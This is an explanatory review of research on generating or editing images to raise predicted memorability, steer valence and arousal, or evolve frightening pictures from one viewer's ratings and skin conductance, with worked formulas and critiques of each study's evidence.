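As α rose, the subject usually became larger and moved towards the centre. Snakes and necklaces became rounder or squarer. Backgrounds became plainer, extra objects disappeared, and some dogs' eyes became more expressive. Colours grew brighter and stronger, and subjects that could plausibly be red, such as bell peppers, often turned red.

The team measured most of these properties and compared them with players' memory. Size was most strongly related to recognition, followed by brightness and then by how well centred the subject was. Redness was only weakly related. No single property predicted recognition as well as α did. Because the properties changed together, these comparisons cannot show which of them caused people to remember.

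To isolate the effect of object size, the team replaced MemNet with a program that measured the size of the object, and learned a new direction that only enlarged it. They chose a range of α, from −0.8 to 0.8, that seemed to them to enlarge objects as much as the memorability edit had. People remembered pictures with larger objects better, but the coefficient was only 0.11. From a hit rate of 60%, the largest enlargement would reach about 62%, compared with 69% for the memorability edit. Size therefore seems to account for part of the effect but not most of it, though the comparison is inexact because the team matched the two sets of edits by eye and tested them in separate games.

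*Memorability* (Bylinskii, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that, in ordinary photographs, even animals and vehicles become less memorable when many objects compete for attention. This supports the idea that removing clutter helps. The review also reports that colour and contrast have little or no relationship with memorability in most photographs, so the brighter colours may have accompanied the useful changes without contributing much.

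The more "canonical" cheeseburger is harder to reconcile with Jing and colleagues' finding that people best remember the least typical members of a class. This may be because MemNet learned from a mixture of very different scenes, in which a large, clear object stands out, while Jing and colleagues compared teapots with other teapots, where a large, clear teapot does not. They also trained a diffusion model on the teapots people had remembered best, and it learned to add striking textures to a teapot instead of enlarging it. They measured the gain in memorability with their own predictor, so it is unknown whether people would remember the new teapots better.

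### Beauty and pleasantness

Nothing in the method is specific to memory. Any predictor whose score changes smoothly with the picture can take MemNet's place, and Goetschalckx and colleagues tried two others. One estimates how beautiful a photograph is. The other, which they trained themselves and called EmoNet, estimates valence. (This is not Kragel's EmoNet.)

The edits for beauty changed the lighting, the colours and how much of the picture was in focus. Edits for higher valence often made pictures more colourful, blurred the background and turned skies bluer. In one picture, a teddy bear seemed to smile more. Edits for lower valence often turned the subject's gaze away from the viewer.

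| Property to increase | Predicted score | Log odds of recognition | Did viewers rate the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | +0.68 | +1.92 | Not needed; recognition measures it |
| Object size | +0.07 | +0.11 | Not needed; software measures it |
| Beauty | +0.72 | +0.72 | No |
| Valence | +0.44 | Not tested | No |

*Increase per unit of α, from Goetschalckx and colleagues. The range of α for object size was four times as wide as for memorability.*

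The beauty and valence versions of GANalyze both raised their predictors' scores, but no experiment tested whether viewers felt differently. People saw the beauty edits only in the memory game, and nobody asked them whether the pictures were more beautiful. In that game, a 0.2 increase in α would raise a hit rate of 60% to about 63%. The valence edits were never tested on people.

GANalyze's memory result shows that raising a predictor's score can change a human reaction, but it doesn't show that the same will happen with a different predictor and a different reaction. This is the most important limit of GANalyze as evidence about emotional impact. A smile on a teddy bear makes the bear look happier, which may be enough to raise a valence score without making the viewer any happier.

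### Several directions

GANalyze finds one way to raise a score, though there may be many. Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, extended the method to find several at once. Pinar Yanardag, who had worked on the Nightmare Machine, was one of the team. They replaced the fixed direction θ with small networks, so that the i-th edit becomes

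Fᵢ(z, α) = z + α · NNᵢ(z)

Because each network receives z, it can send a cheeseburger and a flamingo in different directions. The team trained all the networks together on

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ sim(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the GANalyze loss for the i-th edit. The second part measures how similar the results of two edits are in latent space, so it penalises networks that find the same solution.

With three directions, the edits differed in colour, background and position but produced similar scores. Finding many directions was harder. The average gain in the score was 0.08 with three or five directions but 0.02 with ten.

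The new method also moved the scores further than GANalyze did in the same test. The predicted memorability score rose by 0.90 per unit of α, compared with 0.52 for GANalyze, and the predicted valence score rose by 1.02, compared with 0.28. The pictures became slightly less realistic by a standard automatic measure, and Kocasari and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes.

The two methods sometimes raised the same score by making opposite changes. To increase valence, GANalyze tended to make the subject smaller and less centred, while the newer method made it larger and more centred. Viewers might enjoy both kinds of picture, or neither. Kocasari and colleagues did not test their edits on people, so the steeper slopes show only that their method is better at changing the predictors' scores.

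A second predictor would not necessarily resolve this. When Kyle-Davidson and colleagues tested an independent memorability predictor on their generated kitchens, its scores did not correlate significantly with people's hit rates in the memory test. The predictor did score the "memorable" versions higher on average than their counterparts. The hit rates were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.3 between two halves of the viewers, which would make it hard for any predictor to correlate strongly with them.

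### From generated pictures to real faces

Goetschalckx and colleagues warn about misuse of their method, "especially when applied to images of people or faces", and call for better ways to detect generated images. Their own system posed little such risk, because ImageNet only occasionally includes people and BigGAN could not produce realistic ones. The system also could not edit a photograph, because it needed the z that produces an image, and photographs don't come with one.

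Other methods do not share these limits. The 2013 face editor already worked on photographs of real people. MIT News' *Never forget a face* describes how a job applicant might use it to make a portrait more memorable to employers, or how a film-maker might make background actors less memorable so that they don't distract from the leads. More recently, *Modeling subjective and objective face memorability in a common latent space* (Rim, Berman and colleagues, 2025) also uses a latent space to study faces.

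Kocasari and colleagues similarly warn that malicious users could apply their method to images of real people. They also point to a way to supply the missing z. A technique called *inversion* searches for a list of numbers from which the generator will reproduce a given photograph. Software can then add αθ to that list, as it would for a generated image.

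## Editing photographs and writing prompts to reach a target emotion

People who want a picture to produce a certain feeling usually start with an existing photograph or a sentence describing the picture they want. Systems newer than GANalyze work with both. They can also target specific values, such as a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.3, rather than only increasing or decreasing a property.

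### Three ways to edit a photograph

Gebhardt and colleagues, for example, built three editors that alter photographs to calm social media feeds. All three edit toward a valence of 0.5 and an arousal of 0, but they differ in how much of the picture they can change. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Regulates Emotional Response to Reduce Online Engagement* (2025), an earlier version of the paper discussed above, describes the method.

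The team built the predictor by retraining an object-recognition network on 20,460 pictures from ten collections, including IAPS, NAPS and OASIS, after converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On pictures left out of training, its predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal.

The first editor changes the whole frame at once. It can adjust exposure, saturation, colour, contrast and sharpness, and it can shift or rescale the picture slightly. It minimises the formula given earlier, here with the difference in content written out:

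w₁ · (1 − cos(c, ĉ)) + w₂ · ‖(0.5, 0) − (v̂, â)‖

Here c and ĉ are lists of numbers with which CLIP describes the original and the edited picture. Their cosine similarity, cos(c, ĉ), is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The predictor supplies v̂ and â, the valence and arousal of the edited picture, and the double bars stand for the distance between that prediction and the target. (The later version of the paper squares this distance.)

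Suppose the predictor gives a photograph of a football crowd a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.7. The distance to the target is √(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.76. Muting the colours might change the prediction to 0.75 and 0.6, which reduces the distance to 0.65. When the team tested this editor on people, it set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.15. With those weights, reducing the distance by 0.11 takes about 0.017 off the total, so muting the colours lowers the total only if the similarity falls by less than that.

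The paper prints this formula with cos(c, ĉ) where 1 − cos(c, ĉ) should be. As printed, it would make the software look for a picture as unlike the original as possible. The stated aim is high similarity, so this is almost certainly a notation error.

The second editor uses a GAN that splits a photograph into a content code, which covers things like people and chairs, and a style code, which covers things like colour and texture. It keeps the content code and looks for the style code s that minimises

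w₁ · |E(I) − E(D(E(I), s))| + w₂ · ‖(0.5, 0) − R(D(E(I), s))‖

E extracts the content code from the photograph I, D builds a picture from a content code and a style code, and R is the predictor. A strange enough style could distort the objects in the picture. To prevent this, the first part of the formula compares the original content code with the one E extracts from the finished picture.

The third editor is the guided diffusion model described earlier. It needs something to keep the new picture close to the old one, so a GPT-4 model first writes a caption for the photograph. At each step, the editor calculates

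ε̃ = w · ε(z, C) + (1 − w) · ε(z, ∅) + s · ∇‖(0.5, 0) − R(z)‖

and removes some of this estimated noise from the half-formed picture z. The network's estimate of the noise is ε(z, C) when it receives the caption C, and ε(z, ∅) when it receives no caption. The team set w to 2, which makes the first two parts 2ε(z, C) − ε(z, ∅). This exaggerates the difference that the caption makes, so that a woman doing yoga in a kitchen remains a woman doing yoga in a kitchen.

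The last part of the formula is the guidance. Its gradient, marked ∇, is the direction that would move z away from the target emotion fastest. The editor subtracts ε̃, so the picture moves the opposite way, towards the target. The number s, which the team set to 0.2, controls the strength of the guidance.

The printed formula leaves out this gradient and adds only the distance. The distance is a single number, such as 0.76, so adding it would change every part of z equally, whatever the picture showed, and would not indicate which direction to move z. The team calls its method classifier guidance, which by definition uses a gradient, so this mistake also seems to be only in the notation.

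The diffusion editor also needs its own predictor, because one trained on finished photographs would have trouble with a picture that is still mostly noise. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore added varying amounts of noise to the rated pictures and trained a second predictor on the signals in the middle layer of the diffusion network. Using the middle layer also saves memory, because the software computes the gradient through only half of the network.

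### What the editors changed

The editors moved the predicted scores further towards the target when the team gave the emotional part of the formula more weight. Two versions of the diffusion editor that used words instead of a predictor did worse. In one, the team added a sentence to the caption asking for low arousal and neutral valence, but the effects were inconsistent. In the other, a GPT-4 model removed emotive words from the caption, but this did not lower the predicted valence.

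The editors can also raise a score, as the team found when it set other targets for 500 Instagram photographs. With the two simpler editors, a request to raise valence by 0.2 raised predicted valence by only about 0.03, and a similar request for arousal raised predicted arousal by about 0.02. These shifts are much smaller than the predictor's typical error, although some of that error will cancel out because it is the same before and after an edit. More extreme requests could turn pictures entirely black. The diffusion editor produced larger changes. When the target was high valence and high arousal, people in the pictures became more attractive and smiled more broadly.

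When the aim was to calm viewers, the diffusion editor aged people and covered them up, but it also made other changes. It made a surfer on a large wave smaller, a small dog in a camper van less cute, and the background of a starry night simpler. It also removed a woman lying on a wooden deck at sunset. The team had required that an edited picture not give viewers different information, and removing the subject of a portrait clearly violates this requirement.

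Some changes also contradicted what psychologists know about colour. Strong colours tend to make pictures more pleasant and more arousing, so a calming edit should weaken them. The two simpler editors instead increased saturation, and the predictor still scored the results as calmer.

### Were viewers calmer?

The team recruited 59 people online and excluded three who had rated every picture identically, leaving 56. Each person saw 12 photographs in five versions: the original, a greyscale copy and one from each editor. They looked at each picture for at least five seconds, then rated their own valence and arousal and the picture's quality. The order of the versions varied between people.

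| Version | Average valence | Arousal compared with original | Quality compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.43 | – | – |
| Greyscale | 4.23 | Lower | Lower |
| Whole-frame settings | 4.32 | No clear difference | Lower |
| Style code | 4.23 | No clear difference | Lower |
| Diffusion | 5.23 | Lower | No clear difference |

*Ratings from Gebhardt and colleagues. A valence of 5 is neutral.*

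Of the three editors, only the diffusion editor lowered arousal. The style editor moved average valence slightly further from neutral. Turning the pictures grey lowered arousal about as much as the diffusion editor did, so the diffusion editor's main advantage over a grey filter, which phones already have, is that its pictures look better.

The average valence of 5.23 is close to the target of 5, but it doesn't show that individual pictures became more neutral, because it combines equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant photographs. For example, if the unpleasant originals averaged 2.40 and the pleasant ones 6.46, the overall average would be the reported 4.43. An editor that worked as intended might bring the two groups to 4.80 and 5.66, for an average of 5.23. But an editor that made every picture 0.8 points more pleasant would bring them to 3.20 and 7.26, which also average 5.23, and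 the pleasant pictures would be further from neutral than before. Separate averages for the two groups would show which of these happened.

The choice of photographs probably favoured the editors too. The team started with 17 and dropped five because the changes were barely visible or had introduced obvious faults. All 17 came from NAPS, one of the collections used to train the predictor, so the predictor's scores for the originals may have been unusually accurate. The results are therefore better evidence of what the diffusion editor can do under favourable conditions than of what it would do to a random photograph. People looked at all the versions for about the same time.

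### Blending prompts in CogBlender

Someone who starts with text can ask a generator for "a joyful, peaceful valley", but a valley that is 80% of the way from miserable to joyful is harder to describe in words. Dang, He and colleagues (2026) solve this in *CogBlender* by writing prompts for the emotional extremes and mixing their effects during generation.

Valence and arousal give four extreme combinations. If the original prompt is "a valley", the prompt for low valence and low arousal might be "a desolate, misty valley rendered in cold, muted tones". The team trained a language model to write these prompts by changing one property at a time. The order matters somewhat, since the property changed first tends to end up closer to its target. CogBlender therefore writes one prompt in each order and picks between them at random at every step.

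The generator, FLUX.2, gradually turns noise into a picture, much like a diffusion model. At each step, its network outputs a *velocity*, which specifies how to change every number in the half-formed picture. CogBlender obtains a velocity for each extreme prompt and averages them, using the weights

wₖ(s) = ∏ᵢ (sᵢ aᵢᵏ + (1 − sᵢ)(1 − aᵢᵏ))

Here sᵢ is the requested score for property i, from 0 to 1, and aᵢᵏ is 1 if extreme k is high in that property and 0 if it is low. Each property contributes sᵢ if the extreme is high in it and 1 − sᵢ if it is low, and CogBlender multiplies these contributions together.

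For a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.3, the weights are:

| Extreme prompt | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and calm | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Pleasant and arousing | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Unpleasant and calm | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Unpleasant and arousing | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

The weights always add up to 1. CogBlender then combines 75% of this average with 25% of the velocity for the original prompt, to keep the result close to what the user asked for. The pleasant, calm valley therefore contributes 42% of the final velocity and the plain valley 25%. Raising the share of the extreme prompts brings the emotion closer to the target but makes the picture match the original prompt less closely.

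CogBlender has no predictor in its loop, so it relies on the language model for what a pleasant or arousing valley looks like, and nothing corrects the picture if the model is wrong. However, this also means there is no score that a search could raise through changes viewers would not notice.

Dang and colleagues used predictors to evaluate the results, and the results for arousal were poor. The team requested scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally often, and the predicted arousal differed from the requested value by 0.299 on average. If every picture had scored 0.5, the average error would have been 0.30. The error for valence was 0.257, only a little better.

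People's ratings were much closer to the targets. Thirty people saw pictures by CogBlender and by Nano Banana 2, a Google DeepMind generator that received the target in ordinary words, such as "slightly happy, powerful". They rated 15 pictures from each system for each property, including the third, *dominance*, which is how much the viewer feels in control.

| Property | Correlation: CogBlender | Correlation: Nano Banana 2 | Average error: CogBlender | Average error: Nano Banana 2 |
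|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| Arousal | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.190 | 0.237 |
| Dominance | 0.594 | 0.147 | 0.203 | 0.277 |

*Agreement between requested scores and people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, from Dang and colleagues*

Plain prompting worked as well as blending for valence, so anyone who wants a pleasant or unpleasant picture from a modern generator can ask for one directly. Blending seems to help more with arousal and dominance, which are harder to express in a few adjectives, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were so few pictures.

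The human and predictor evaluations gave different errors, though these are not strictly comparable because the two evaluations used different sets of pictures. But the predictor probably gave too many pictures a middling arousal score, including some that people found clearly calm or clearly exciting. Evaluating pictures with a predictor can therefore miss a real effect as well as show a false one.

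CogBlender also accepts memorability as a target. In one example, it turned a surfer towards the camera and changed their expression. Only MemNet scored these pictures, and its scores rose with the requested memorability. No one played a memory game with them, so the evidence is weaker than for GANalyze in 2019. None of the systems in the comparison could make pictures with very low predicted memorability.

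*Barycentric Guidance* (2026) offers the same kind of graded control for existing pictures. It steers general-purpose image editors towards a chosen valence and arousal, using instructions to change the mood of the people and surroundings while keeping the photograph realistic.

### Training the generator on the scores

Researchers can also use a predictor to train the generator itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a network produces several outputs, receives a score (the *reward*) for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored higher. In *EmoFeedback²*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025) used this method first to train a predictor and then to train a generator with that predictor.

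The predictor is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, trained on 14,563 pictures. At least five people had rated each picture's valence and arousal from 1 to 9. Training rewarded any answer within half a point of the average rating. This worked better than a reward that depended on the exact size of the error, perhaps because the ratings are not accurate enough to justify more precision.

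The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, then made eight pictures for each prompt and target. The reward R for each picture depended on how close the predictor's scores were to the target. The training program compared each reward with the others in the group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

For example, if four pictures earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The best picture gets an Â of about 1.3 and the worst about −1.3. Training makes the steps that led to the best picture more likely and those that led to the worst less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the generator's original behaviour plays the same role as the limit on an edited photograph.

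After training, the system can also improve its prompts. It makes eight pictures, and the predictor selects the one closest to the target emotion and the one furthest from it. The same vision-language model then describes what the better picture does well, suggests changes and rewrites the prompt. Shu and colleagues compare this to following a gradient, with written advice in place of numbers. Three rounds take 51 seconds on one graphics processor.

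The team scored the results with a separate predictor, averaging the errors for valence and arousal. The original generator's error was 1.24 points. Rewriting prompts reduced it to 0.79, retraining the generator reduced it to 0.74, and doing both reduced it to 0.64. Rewriting prompts alone therefore achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement. More people can use rewriting, because it requires only the ability to send text to a generator, while retraining requires access to the generator's internal settings.

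Twenty people then rated pictures for 100 prompts without knowing the targets. Their average ratings missed the target by 0.62 points for valence and 0.72 for arousal. For the best of four other generators, the gaps were 0.93 and 0.90. In a second test, the team raised the requested valence or arousal in steps. People's ratings also rose in 87% of steps for valence and 84% for arousal. For three general-purpose generators, the figures were between 52% and 61%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

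General-purpose generators did much worse here than Nano Banana 2 did on valence in the study by Dang and colleagues. Nano Banana 2 is newer and may follow emotional instructions better. If so, the advantage of special training will shrink as general-purpose generators improve, at least for valence.

These ratings also concern the emotion a picture conveys, which may differ from what the viewer feels. *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise rewards a generator for reaching a target valence and arousal, but its evaluation has another weakness. Its 30 raters saw the target, such as "very happy and excited", and judged how well each picture reflected it. They gave the new system 4.32 out of 5 and an earlier one, EmotiCrafter, 3.67. A rater who knows the target can recognise a grinning crowd as a good attempt at excitement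 without feeling excited.

Participants in other recent studies answered better questions. For *MooD* (2026), a system for editing photographs, 33 people rated valence and arousal without knowing the targets. In *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026), participants judged whether an edited picture evoked the target valence compared with the original. Some trials showed the same picture twice, so anyone who reported a change there was not paying attention. For *EmoScene* (2026), people compared its pictures with EmotiCrafter's in pairs, which can show whether one system is better but not whether either reaches its target.

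### Searching while the picture forms

*MUSE* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the generator unchanged and runs a new search for every picture. A generator receives its prompt as *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. MUSE adds tokens that correspond to no real word and adjusts them until a predictor assigns the picture to the requested emotion. The predictor is a classifier for the eight emotions used in EmoSet.

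At each step, the software estimates the finished picture, passes that estimate to the classifier, and uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the extra tokens. Ordinary guidance changes the picture directly, which can conflict with the prompt. When the prompt and the emotion are both supplied as tokens, the generator can account for them together. For the prompt "a park" and the target emotion excitement, MUSE added a dancing crowd.

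The search minimises

L = L_target − λ₁ L_inherent − λ₂ L_similar

Each L is large when the classifier gives its emotion a low probability, so reducing L_target makes the requested emotion more likely. Subtracting the other two losses makes two emotions less likely: the one the scene already has, such as contentment in a park, and one that resembles the target, such as disgust when the target is sadness. These two terms have very small weights, and adding them raised the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the right emotion only from 66.8% to 68.4%.

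The timing of the emotional search matters much more. If it starts at the beginning of generation, the classifier assigns the target emotion to 74% of pictures, but they match their prompts poorly. If it starts too late, the scene is already fixed and the figure falls to 16%. MUSE starts the search once the emerging picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt is high enough.

How good the results look depends heavily on which classifier judges them. The team tried three:

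| Classifier | MUSE | EmoGen | Stable Diffusion with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that guided MUSE | 68% | 31% | 15% |
| Different design, same training pictures | 59% | 29% | 16% |
| Same design, different training pictures | 32% | 29% | 17% |

*Share of pictures assigned to the requested emotion, from Xia and colleagues. Guessing would give 12.5%. EmoGen is an earlier system for generating emotional pictures.*

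Each classifier gives MUSE's pictures higher scores when it was also used to guide them. MUSE is more than twice as accurate as EmoGen when measured with the classifier that guided it, but less than four percentage points ahead when measured with a classifier trained on other pictures. When the team guided MUSE with the second classifier instead, the order of its two scores reversed, with 55% from the first classifier and 72% from the second.

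Xia and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last row to that classifier's smaller training set. This may partly explain them, since a weaker classifier would misclassify more pictures from every method. But EmoGen's score barely fell, while MUSE's fell by more than half, so some of MUSE's apparent success must come from features that only classifiers trained on EmoSet associate with the target emotion.

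In a blind comparison of four systems, fifteen participants ranked MUSE's pictures best at conveying the intended emotion. MUSE's average rank was 1.90, where 1 is best, compared with 2.56 for EmoGen and an expected 2.5 for random ranking. These ranks don't show how much better MUSE's pictures were.

### Letting people refine the pictures

The Library of AI-Generated Affective Images is a useful comparison because its makers used image generators but no predictor. Psychologists need new pictures for experiments on emotion, and many of the existing ones are decades old. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the library's images, with people judging the results at every stage.

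The researchers started with 284 pictures that had produced strong reactions in earlier research and 78 neutral ones. ChatGPT wrote a description of each picture, and generators such as Midjourney made new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers then corrected faults, for example by redoing hands or removing a second medal from a winner's neck. They also invented new scenes. They chose the best pictures for each of 12 categories, including fear, disgust, awe, craving and two kinds of love, and adapted some of them to different cultures, sexes and ages.

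In six studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated 847 of these pictures. Participants saw each picture for four seconds, then rated how strongly they had felt each emotion on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated their own feelings, so these studies come closer to measuring emotional impact than most of those above.

The intended emotion received the highest average rating for 544 of the 847 generated pictures (64%), compared with 54% of 96 pictures from existing collections. In a direct comparison, the generated pictures produced the intended emotion at an average strength of 4.75 and the existing ones at 4.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arousal was slightly higher for the generated pictures (2.29 versus 2.17), but both figures are near the bottom of the scale. When people saw matching pictures side by side, they most often said that both had affected them equally.

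Although the averages were similar, the generated pictures produced more amusement and awe than the existing ones, and slightly less anger, disgust and sadness.

Behnke and colleagues expected people to react more strongly to pictures set in their own part of the world. Local experts reviewed the adapted pictures, and the team corrected about a third of them in response. Pictures that matched the viewer's region did produce the intended emotion more strongly, but the difference was tiny, with an average strength of 4.70 compared with 4.61 for other pictures. However, region is a very coarse description of a viewer, since people from the same region can fear quite different things.

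## Evolving frightening images from one viewer's own responses

Software can learn what frightens one person by showing them pictures and using their reactions to choose the next ones. The viewer replaces the predictor, so the scores are no longer averages over strangers. But each score takes the viewer's time, and a person might rate only a few hundred pictures before getting tired or bored.

A viewer also provides only a rating, without the kind of gradient that GANalyze got from MemNet, so the search has to proceed by trial and error. *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024) used an *evolutionary search*, which tries a batch of pictures, favours those that scored best and varies them to make the next batch.

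### One cycle of the search

The generator makes each picture from a list of numbers, called its code. The search starts with a central code and picks eight random codes near it. The generator turns these into pictures, and the viewer rates how frightening each one is. The software then moves the centre towards the codes of the most frightening pictures and picks eight new codes around it.

For their search method, Valevicius and colleagues cite Nikolaus Hansen's tutorial on the CMA evolution strategy (the letters stand for covariance matrix adaptation). In its standard form, the method draws each code as

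xₖ = m + σ · yₖ, with yₖ drawn from N(0, C)

Here m is the centre and σ sets how far the new codes spread out from it. C is a table that determines which numbers vary most and which tend to vary together. After the viewer has rated the batch, the new centre is

m = Σᵢ wᵢ x₍ᵢ₎

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the code of the i-th most frightening picture. With the method's usual settings and a batch of eight, the top four pictures get weights of about 0.53, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04, and the other four get none.

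Suppose a viewer is most afraid of a wasp, followed by a spider, a snake and a crab, and the first number in their codes is 1.2, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5. The first number of the new centre is then

0.53 × 1.2 + 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.14 × (−0.3) + 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85

If the old centre had a 0 in that place, the next eight pictures will cluster around 0.85. The software does the same for every other number. It also adjusts C, so the next batch varies more in the directions that have produced frightening pictures.

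Only the order of the ratings affects the centre. Someone who never rates a picture above 3 steers the search the same way as someone who never rates one below 6, provided they rank the pictures alike. But someone who finds all eight pictures harmless still produces a ranking, and the search will follow it even if it is meaningless.

### From monkeys' neurons to people's fear

Valevicius and colleagues took the idea from experiments that Carlos Ponce and colleagues published in 2019. Ponce's team recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and used each neuron's response as the score. They selected the codes of the pictures that excited a neuron most, then recombined and randomly altered them to produce images that activated it especially strongly.

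Their generator can make countless combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that need not resemble any object, according to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study that used the same closed-loop approach. This helps when nobody knows what a neuron responds to.

But the choice of generator also affects whether the search succeeds. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce used the responses of neurons at three stages of the monkey visual system to guide image generators, including BigGAN, which GANalyze also uses. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* explains that the search is easy when a neuron's response rises steadily along one direction in the latent space, and much harder when the relationship is more complicated. The same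 presumably applies when a person's fear guides the search.

### Why the search needed fewer dimensions

Valevicius and colleagues used Stable unCLIP, a diffusion model that generates an image from the 768 numbers CLIP uses to describe an image. When they let the search change all 768 numbers, the images never converged on any particular subject.

This may be because each search had only 80 ratings, in ten batches of eight, with which to set 768 numbers. A random step in n dimensions typically moves only 1/√n of its length along any one direction. A step therefore moves about 3.6% of its length in a direction that makes the picture more frightening when there are 768 dimensions, and about 11% when there are 80. The batches were also smaller than the sizes recommended by the usual rule for this search method, which are 23 candidates for 768 dimensions and 17 for 80.

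The team therefore collected the CLIP codes of 2,700 animal pictures and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of codes differs most. They kept the first 80 directions, v₁ to v₈₀, and wrote every code as

x = x̄ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈₀v₈₀

where x̄ is the average code of the animal pictures. The search changed only the 80 numbers a₁ to a₈₀, and the software converted the result back into 768 numbers for the generator. The pictures now settled on recognisable kinds of animal within about six batches.

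This change both reduced the number of dimensions and removed everything that wasn't an animal. A search through 80 dimensions taken from pictures of all kinds would help show which mattered more. The restricted search could find a wasp or a snake but not a needle, a clown or the view from a high ledge, so someone whose worst fear is heights would only get animals that frighten them less.

### Fear ratings and skin conductance

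Twenty people rated their fear of each picture on a continuous ten-point scale while a wearable sensor measured their *skin conductance responses*, brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. Psychologists use these responses as a bodily sign of arousal.

Each person went through three searches of ten batches each, or 240 pictures in all. Fear ratings guided one search and skin conductance responses guided another. In the remaining search, the software gave the pictures random scores. This search served as a control, because people's ratings might rise or fall over 80 pictures whatever the software does.

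| What guided the search | Fear compared with the random condition | Where the pictures tended to end up |
|---|---|---|
| Fear ratings | +1.67 | Insects |
| Skin conductance | −0.05 | Insects |
| Random scores | – | Mammals |

*Average difference in fear ratings over the last three batches, from Valevicius and colleagues*

The pictures evolved from fear ratings were more frightening than the random ones by about a sixth of the scale, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The pictures evolved from skin conductance were no more frightening than the random ones. The paper reports this difference as 0.05 without a sign, but the skin-conductance pictures must have scored slightly lower, because the ratings-based pictures scored 1.72 above them and 1.67 above the random ones. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.94).

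The team has since published a fuller version in the journal *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences*. Skoltech's *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026), an announcement from a co-author's institute, describes the same pattern in 20 people. Pictures became scarier with each round when ratings guided the search, but when the bodily signal guided it, they were on average no scarier than the reference images.

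The announcement also says the team trained a model on participants' data to generate scarier images. Like press accounts of the Nightmare Machine, this probably overstates what changed. The 2024 paper describes a search that recombines the codes of pictures, but it doesn't mention retraining the generator.

### Why the sensor was a weaker guide

In this experiment, a sensor was a much worse guide to fear than a rating, even though people can exaggerate or misjudge their feelings and can't easily choose how much they sweat. Someone who tried to evolve frightening pictures secretly, using readings from a viewer's wristband, would have done no better than by picking at random.

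Sweating isn't specific to fear, because surprise, disgust and interest can all cause it. Fear and sweating also seem to depend on partly different processes in the brain. *Subjective fear experiences and objective fear responses differ in brain phenomena* (2019), from Japan's medical research agency, AMED, describes a study that used patterns of brain activity to link people's reported fear to different areas from those linked to sweating and changes in the pupil.

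The readings may also have been too noisy. The search had only one skin conductance reading per picture, and skin conductance varies for reasons unrelated to the picture and tends to respond less as a person gets used to what they are seeing.

The insects are a reason to doubt that the signal was all noise. If it had been, the pictures should have ended up near the random ones, among the mammals. Valevicius and colleagues suggest that sweating led the search to animals that people commonly fear, but that the pictures lacked whatever makes such an animal consciously frightening. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from the average position of the final pictures on a map of similarity, and the paper gives no statistical test of the difference.

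The comparison also favours the search guided by fear ratings, because Valevicius and colleagues judged all three searches by those ratings. The 2024 paper doesn't report whether the search guided by skin conductance raised skin conductance. If it did, the participants sweated more without feeling more afraid, which would be good evidence that sweating and fear can vary independently. If it didn't, the search failed, and we can learn little from the result about how sweating and fear are related.

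### How personal were the pictures?

Skoltech presents the method as personalised, and each search used only one person's responses. But the searches guided by ratings tended to end with images of insects. If most people's searches lead to similar images, a therapist or an advertiser could show everyone a picture of a large insect without collecting ratings.

The 2024 paper shows that a person's ratings can guide a search towards more frightening pictures, but not that the resulting pictures frighten that person more than they frighten other people. One way to test this would be to show each participant the final pictures from somebody else's search and check whether their own frightened them more. The paper reports no such comparison.

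### A predictor that learns during the session

The viewer need not replace the predictor entirely. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, train a small predictor on one person's responses while the session is still going on. For a new picture with code z, it predicts the score

f̂(z) = k(z, Z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

Here Z holds the codes of the pictures already rated and y their scores. The list k(z, Z) measures how similar the new picture is to each of these, K measures how similar they are to one another, and λ allows for noise in the scores. In effect, a picture gets a high predicted score if it resembles pictures that the viewer rated highly. The formula is smooth, so the software can compute its gradient, which it can't do for the viewer's actual responses. It can use the gradient to adjust the picture's code towards a higher predicted score and have a diffusion model draw the result.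 MindPilot can also cross and mutate picture codes, as in an evolutionary search.

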